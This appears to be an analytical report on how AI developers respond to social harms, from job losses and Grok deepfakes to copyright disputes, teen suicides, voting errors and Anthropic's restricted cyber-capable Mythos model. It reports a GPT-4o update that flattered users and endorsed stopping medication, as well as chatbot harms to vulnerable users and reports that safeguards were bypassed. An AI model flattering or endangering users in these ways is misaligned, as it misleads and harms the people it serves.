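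Anthropic has gone further in proposing policy. Alongside Amodei's essay, it released a plan for job displacement and promised substantial funding for it. Amodei wants tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, grants for training, and wage insurance, which makes up the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains. Anthropic could have to pay such a tax, so the proposal would cost it more than a research grant does, but only if a government adopted it.

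Amodei also says that Anthropic encourages customers to do more with their existing staff instead of just cutting costs, and looks for ways to keep people active in work they share with AI. These would be changes to products or sales, the third level of response. Outsiders can't easily check them, and customers can still dismiss staff.

Warnings about jobs have led to many statements and a good deal of research, but no developer is known to have delayed a model because of jobs. Nor is any developer known to have limited a model's features or raised its price for that reason, although a company might do either without explaining why. Delays over security are easy to find. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its cyber abilities, and a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered the news (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber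 capabilities*, 2026).

The same essay contains the clearest evidence that this is deliberate. Amodei proposes mandatory testing of the most powerful models by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous ones. He limits this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could not block a release because of job losses, although Amodei has warned about them more prominently than any other executive.

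### What has happened to employment so far

The evidence on jobs is mixed, and nothing on the scale of Amodei's forecast has happened yet. Unemployment in the United States was far below 10% in late 2026, although the five-year period in his forecast does not end until 2030.

Young workers may already be losing out to AI. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The economists controlled for shocks that hit whole companies, but other causes, such as the end of a boom in technology hiring, could still explain some of the fall.

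Yale University's Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market two months later and found no clear disruption. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. A Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official pay records found that chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or hours by the end of 2024. All three studies predate the much more capable models of 2026, so they are better evidence about the first years of chatbots than about what comes next.

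This uncertainty gives developers a reason to wait before changing a release. But it cannot fully explain why they treat social harms differently from security threats, because Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse without proof that their models could enable it.

### Whether one company's restraint would save jobs

Developers can defend releasing models that may put people out of work by arguing that withholding them would not save the jobs. If Anthropic withheld a model, an employer that wanted to replace its support staff could buy one from OpenAI or Google, or download a Chinese model with open weights. Anthropic would lose the sale and any influence over how employers use AI. It reasoned in much the same way about catastrophic risk when it dropped its pledge to pause.

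The argument is sound for a model that rivals already match, but weaker for a developer that is ahead. Suppose a new model lets employers replace 100,000 workers who earn $5,000 a month, and a rival will sell an equally good model in four months. Withholding the first model until then would not save any jobs permanently, but it would give the workers up to four more months of pay, worth up to 100,000 × 4 × $5,000, or $2 billion. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many employers would need more than four months to reorganise their work around either model. Customers would also have to wait for the benefits, including any new jobs the model might create.

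The same argument about rivals is in one way stronger for cyberattacks than for job losses, because one careless developer is enough to equip attackers everywhere. Job losses depend on how many employers adopt AI and what they pay for it. If a large supplier held back, the others might run short of computing power or raise their prices, and some employers would keep their staff a little longer. Yet developers have withheld models over cyberattacks and not over job losses, so the existence of rivals can't be the whole explanation.

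A better explanation is that extra time helps more with security flaws than with job losses. In four months, software makers can repair many of the flaws that a withheld model has found, and those repairs still protect users when a rival's model arrives. Workers can do much less in that time, since learning a new occupation usually takes longer, and Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act. A developer can also give a hacking model to defenders first and keep it from criminals. It can't separate harmful users from legitimate ones in this way when the concern is jobs, because a company that automates its support desk is an ordinary customer using the product as intended.

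Competition has also weakened developers' restraint over security. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, some by making a pause depend on competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing down together, provided that well-funded developers in several countries stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. The institute's reviewers want each company to keep its promise whatever the others do. But a joint pause is at least a logical response to competition, because it removes the advantage of continuing while others stop.

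If rivals were the main obstacle to protecting jobs, we would expect developers to ask for a similar limit on everyone. Amodei asks governments to slow job losses and accept some inefficiency in return, but through payments to workers and employers rather than limits on releases. This approach is defensible because money can replace lost wages, whereas blocking a model would deny its benefits to everyone and require officials to guess its effect on employment before anybody had used it. But Amodei also writes that people's need for meaning and purpose is ultimately more important than providing for them, and that policy cannot directly meet it, which weakens the case for relying on payments. Choosing payments over release limits also suits developers commercially, since much of what they hope to sell is work that people now do for pay.

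## Product changes after deepfakes, copying and harm to users, 2025 to 2026

Complaints about some social harms changed products in 2025 and 2026, but warnings about jobs have not visibly changed a release. This may be because developers act on a diffuse harm once there are identifiable victims, a claimant with enough money to sue, or a regulator with the power to punish.

The table shows the number of days from the start of each public episode to the developer's first change or promise of one. In most cases, someone had given a warning well before the episode began.

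| Episode | Counted from | First response, and what followed | Days | Level of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT | Release, 25 April 2025 | New instructions to the model, then withdrawal | 2 | Withdrawal |
| Suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user | Parents' lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Promise of parental controls, which arrived after 34 days | 0 | Safeguards |
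| Film and TV characters in OpenAI's Sora 2 | Launch, 30 September 2025 | Promise of more control for their owners | 3 | Product change |
| Sexual deepfakes by xAI's Grok | Start of the surge, 31 December 2025 | Paid access on X, then a block on some edits | 8 | Safeguards |
| Film characters in ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 | Disney's letter, 13 February 2026 | Promise of safeguards, then a postponed launch | 3 | Delay |
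| Pirated books held by Anthropic | Authors' lawsuit, 19 August 2024 | $1.5 billion settlement | 382 | None |

### Grok and sexual deepfakes

xAI's chatbot Grok has its own account on Elon Musk's social network, X. Users can ask that account for a picture, and it replies in public. In August 2025 campaign groups warned in a letter that xAI was one small step from unleashing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). That same month, a journalist reported that xAI's new video tool had made nude images of Taylor Swift that she had not asked for, as The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) recounts. In late December, X nevertheless let users tell Grok to edit photographs that other people had posted.

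On New Year's Eve, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests soared. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and put the total at about 3 million, including 23,000 images of children. The figure for children is based on 101 pictures in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

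Musk responded to some of the edits with laughing emojis. On 2 January, French ministers reported X to prosecutors, and India's government wrote to the company. On 8 January, X began letting only paying users create images with Grok on its platform. Indonesia blocked Grok two days later, followed by Malaysia and the Philippines. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

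On 14 January, hours after California's attorney general announced his own investigation, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes a further promise to block users from generating such pictures on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". All three Asian governments had restored access by 1 February.

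Outside pressure almost certainly caused these changes. xAI had not acted on the August letter, and it had dismissed reports of sexualised images of children with the words "Legacy Media Lies". But xAI gave up little. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Charging for the feature reduced the number of images but also gave users a reason to subscribe. During the surge, X's head of product had announced the network's highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

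Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit, then went to court because it thought regulators were too slow, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). On 26 March, Amsterdam's district court ordered X and xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people living in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argued that the order in effect applied worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The judge accepted that X had done some work on the problem but found it unclear whether the changes were effective, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*.

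The changes to Grok were not fully effective. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quoted the deepfake specialist Henry Ajder, who thought Grok's safeguards were still worse than those of other mainstream tools. Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters reported findings that Grok would still make sexualised images even when told that the person had not consented. By October Ofcom had got X to improve its age checks, but had not yet decided whether the company had broken the law.

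Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). According to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026), Virginia alleges that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in such images, and Oregon's attorney general called the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug". No court has ruled on these claims, but if they are true, xAI understood the warnings and saw the danger as a selling point.

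*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives some evidence of neglect. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports covered Grok. The team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

The scandal also led to a new law. Within three months, EU governments had proposed a ban on "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), it covers sexual images of children, and realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. This wording does not obviously cover pictures of adults in bikinis,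 which made up much of what Grok produced in January. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban began. The count comes from research for Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement. Together the ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October. One day is too short to judge the law, but Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new law when it had not finished enforcing the existing one. The Commission's case against X over Grok was still open in early December.

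### Sora 2, Seedance 2.0 and Anthropic's pirated books

OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2 with an app for sharing clips. The app required a living person's consent before it put their face in a video, but it allowed film and television characters unless their owners opted out. OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies about this policy shortly before the launch, and Disney had opted out. Users immediately posted many videos of famous cartoon characters. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman promised owners more control, similar to the opt-in rule for faces. In mid-October, OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King after his estate complained.

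These changes affected what Sora could generate, but not its release or training data. No studio had sued OpenAI over Sora, but Disney and Universal had sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June, so the threat of a lawsuit was credible. In December, Disney said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and ChatGPT.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its Sora video app, which AP (2026) said had "raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere". Those alarms probably had little to do with the closure. OpenAI cited its need to focus and the growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that OpenAI was putting business products first as competition increased.

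By January, the app had also fallen out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and website and 24 September for the API. A company worried mainly about deepfakes or copying would probably not have kept selling the model to developers for another six months. Closing Sora ended OpenAI's Disney licence, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*.

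Hollywood had a clearer effect on ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, and clips such as a fistfight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise attracted millions of views. Disney and Paramount sent cease-and-desist letters, and within days ByteDance was hurrying to block famous characters and faces, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix, Sony and the Motion Picture Association also sent letters. The association, which represents the big studios, had never before sent one to a major AI company. It demanded "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

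ByteDance had planned to launch Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March. CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the launch while engineers added safeguards. The evidence is second-hand, from two people who spoke to the news site The Information, and Reuters said in *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) that it could not confirm their account. The account does fit a restriction described in The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, under which ByteDance allowed business customers to distribute Seedance videos only within China.

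By the end of March, ByteDance was offering Seedance in its video editor, CapCut, in several countries, including Brazil and Indonesia but not at first the United States. This version blocked real faces and unlicensed characters. The studios had changed the product and delayed its release, by a couple of weeks in some countries and longer in others, without winning a court case. ByteDance lost sales during the delay while rivals kept selling, so the delay is better evidence that such pressure affects release decisions than OpenAI's quick promise about Sora.

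The largest payment over copying did not change any release. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was lawful but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

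Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work. For 480,000 works, the maximum would be $72 billion, more than five times the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised from investors. The settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files but not to withdraw or retrain Claude.

Anthropic changed where it got its books before these authors sued. Early in 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, then bought and scanned millions of printed books. Alsup's ruling quotes the company as having become "not so gung ho about" using pirated books "for legal reasons". Fear of lawsuits therefore probably changed how Anthropic collected training data, but the settlement mostly determined how much it paid for what it had already done.

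### Flattery, suicides and the limits on teenagers

OpenAI warned in its 2024 report on GPT-4o that people might become emotionally dependent on the model. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI gave the model new instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

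Some of OpenAI's testers had felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. The company had also given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people.

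After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to block a launch over such behaviour even if it could not measure the problem precisely. The commitment is surprisingly strong, since OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its safety framework only ten days before the update.

Some customers wanted the flattering style back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

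The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would soon introduce parental controls. The company later denied responsibility in court, said that Raine had broken its terms of use, and pointed out that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

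OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. Parents could set hours when their child could not use ChatGPT, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter rules to anyone who appeared to be under 18. It had said in August 2025 that it was publishing its plans early because of recent cases, so the lawsuit probably sped up work already under way. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about children's use of chatbots, and in November seven more families and users sued OpenAI.

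The problem was much larger than the number of lawsuits suggests. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed, but it shows that a developer can measure some kinds of distress, at least after release.

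Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play fictional characters, went further. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued it after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company first added warnings and a separate model for teenagers. A year later, after more lawsuits and inquiries, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. This was restricted release, the fourth level of response, and the company lost some of its most devoted users as a result.

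In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's rules in December to allow erotic conversations for verified adults. OpenAI postponed this "adult mode" into 2026, partly to improve its age checks, then delayed it again. In late March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

OpenAI's advisers on well-being had opposed the plan, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and the company's age-estimation system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Concern for minors is therefore a good explanation for the delays, but a weaker one for shelving the feature, because OpenAI closed Sora the same week to focus on business products.

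### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone misusing them. Researchers warned of this in early 2024, when election officials and other experts rated about half of the answers five leading models gave to voters' questions as inaccurate. That year, Google made its Gemini chatbot decline election questions, while other developers directed users to official websites.

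Chatbots were still giving some wrong answers about voting shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on practical matters of voting, and NPR reported that 14% of October's answers were wrong or out of date. Anthropic's Claude gave such answers about a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four gave such answers about 7% of the time on average.

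Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The objection was reasonable, but the non-profit said it had obtained comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. That would be a product change, the third level, but it is unclear how soon after the test it came. No developer is known to have withdrawn or restricted a chatbot over the results.

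Election offices publish the right answers, and a developer can check a model against them before every release, so difficulty of measurement can't explain these errors. But the test did not show that a wrong answer stopped anyone from voting. A person who missed a deadline because of a chatbot might not know that the chatbot was the cause, and would have trouble proving it.

### Victims, money and power

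The explanation works best for copying. Studios own valuable characters, can easily show when a model has reproduced them and can afford years of litigation. With little more than threats, they got OpenAI to change its rules and ByteDance to postpone a launch. Authors had less money individually, but a class action and the damages available under copyright law gave them similar power. The explanation also fits the limits for teenagers, which followed lawsuits by bereaved families and growing interest from regulators.

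Grok's victims were identifiable, but X acted only as governments became involved. Julie Yukari, a Brazilian musician whom users had digitally undressed with Grok, told Reuters that when she protested on X, others asked Grok for even more explicit pictures of her. Even powerful regulators got only partial results, since people were still using Grok to make such images in June, five months after the first restrictions.

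The flattering GPT-4o update is the clearest case against the explanation. OpenAI withdrew it within days, although nobody had sued, no regulator had intervened and the company knew of no particular victim. A similar case began in August 2024, when the chief election officials of five American states complained that Grok had given voters wrong ballot deadlines. The officials had no obvious power to punish Musk, though they could embarrass him. About three weeks later, X made Grok direct users with election questions to Vote.gov, an official website.

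Both of these changes were easy to make. OpenAI still had the previous version of its model, and X only had to add a link. By contrast, Grok's permissiveness attracted users, so removing it completely would have made Grok less appealing. Warnings about jobs may have had so little effect partly because acting on them would be harder for developers. A dismissed worker, though easy to identify, also has no obvious legal claim against the developer.

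This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of complaints, because companies also make fixes that never reach the news. But the postponement of a major model would be harder to miss. Of the episodes here, only the dispute over Seedance visibly delayed a new model, and none delayed a new general-purpose language model.

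## Claude Mythos Preview and release limited to defenders, from April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable language model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The general-purpose model was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence.

An exploit is a program or piece of data that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner has not permitted. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different skills, and an attacker needs both.

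### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the tests that convinced the company this had changed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had since repaired. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment.

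A model may do well on published flaws because they were in its training data, so the team also had Mythos Preview search for zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. It reported thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

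Outsiders could verify very little of this in April because fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fixed, and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers.

Anthropic paid security contractors to check 198 of the model's reports by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and came within one level in 98%. The model did worse in larger checks. By 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, the top two levels. They found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved one of those ratings.

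The software's maintainers were more sceptical still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws still holds after these corrections, but the 89% figure poorly predicted how well the ratings would hold up.

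The best independent assessment, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range: 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose far above their 2025 level in April and May, but the organisations were also spending much more on looking for them.

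This uncertainty does little to weaken Anthropic's stated reason for the restricted release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction, and the evidence of a jump is strongest for that skill.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Early signs during training made Anthropic worry that the model could damage the company's own systems, so it reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using it on 24 February, and Anthropic decided to restrict its release because of what they found in testing. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety framework did not require the restriction.

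Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme it launched with eleven outside organisations. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. All of them had to use the model for defensive security work.

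In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised participants a total of up to $100 million in model usage credits, or about $2 million each on average. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* (2026) mentions reports that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos despite the restriction.

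On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public as Fable 5, and launched Mythos 5 for selected partners. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 routed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for such a release. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but part of the explanation is that Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and gave up on precision. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker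 model.

The strength of the safeguards is less clear. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* found the cautious roll-out justified but reported that people had apparently got round Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release. Anthropic switched both models off three days after the launch in response to the US government's order.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

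### The case for giving defenders a head start

Repairs made while a model is withheld still protect users when rivals catch up, and Anthropic's argument depends on this. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected rivals to have similar models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, tools that test software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. When fuzzers first appeared, people feared they would help attackers, and they did, but they are now a standard part of defence. The team expects language models to favour defenders in the end too, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they publish new code, but thinks attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if developers release models carelessly.

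This argument is good if attackers do not get an equally capable model too soon and defenders can repair flaws during the time they gain. Repairing flaws in that time has proved difficult.

### How many flaws defenders repaired

Companies that control their own code could act quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic repaired that many issues in its internal systems. Companies often make such repairs without announcing them, so outsiders cannot count most of them.

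Flaws in open-source software are easier to track because Anthropic publishes its own count. The May figures below come from the 22 May update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws found by Anthropic's other models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
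| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Critics use a lower figure from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which marks only 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. The count came from Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he called the numbers damning because Anthropic's total of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, while the ledger showed only 15 more fixes.

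Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the disagreement to two different counts. The higher count, 629, covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while the lower, 217, covers only entries the ledger marks as fixed. He also pointed out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. The higher count rose from 421 in early September to 629 in November, so it does not show the standstill Garrity describes. But even on Anthropic's figures, seven in eight reported flaws had no known repair.

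The main obstacle is a shortage of people to check and repair the flaws. Security firms hired by Anthropic reproduce a flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. At their average pace of about 900 a month since April, the rest would take nearly three years. Maintainers then need about two weeks to repair a serious flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

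Anthropic partly avoided the bottleneck of outside checking by sending 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. This gets information to them sooner but leaves them to sort the reports themselves.

Curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, is an example of how much work that can be. In May its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos Preview had "confirmed" and was left with one, of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed assessment. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left to find than most.

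The slow repairs suggest that the head start was too short for volunteers and that much of the money went to the wrong part of the problem. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as it donated to open-source organisations. Participants can use credits to write repairs as well as to find flaws, but a model cannot replace a maintainer who has to decide whether a repair is safe to publish. The slow repairs do not mean that Anthropic should have released the model to everyone in April, because attackers could then have looked for the same flaws while almost all of them were unrepaired.

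A published patch protects only the people who install it. Developers usually keep a flaw's details private for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. Anthropic's own tests suggest that users who delay updating face a much larger threat than before, because its models could build exploits for flaws that had already been patched. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days. That could make companies act faster, but it will be hard on maintainers who already have too many reports.

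By early November, Garrity had found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because the defenders' head start worked, so it does little to settle whether he is right.

### OpenAI's version, and how long the lead lasted

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked the restricted release on a podcast in April. The news site The Slop reported that he parodied a company announcing that it had built a bomb and adding, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." On 30 April he announced that OpenAI would release its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders.

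This was less of a reversal than it looked, because OpenAI already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked the identity of security professionals and gave them models that refused fewer requests. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies in that programme, so OpenAI can't simply have copied the idea. Neowin reported that OpenAI also offered an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers in April.

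OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, which refused many requests about security. Vetted defenders got a version with fewer refusals for work such as checking code and analysing malicious software. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, went to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure, who could use it to test defences with the owner's permission. Even they could not use it to steal passwords or write malicious software.

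OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than the public model. It therefore limited who could use the more permissive version, while Anthropic had at first limited who could use Mythos Preview at all. Two months later Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement as OpenAI, releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

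Anthropic's lead may have been very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mythos Preview succeeded in three. Ten attempts are too few for that difference to show that Mythos Preview is better at such attacks.

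Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the tests were too easy to separate it from GPT-5.5. On newer and harder tests, the version that Glasswing members received was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. On 22 June, less than three months after the first announcement, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). But Epoch AI considers this test one of the easy ones.

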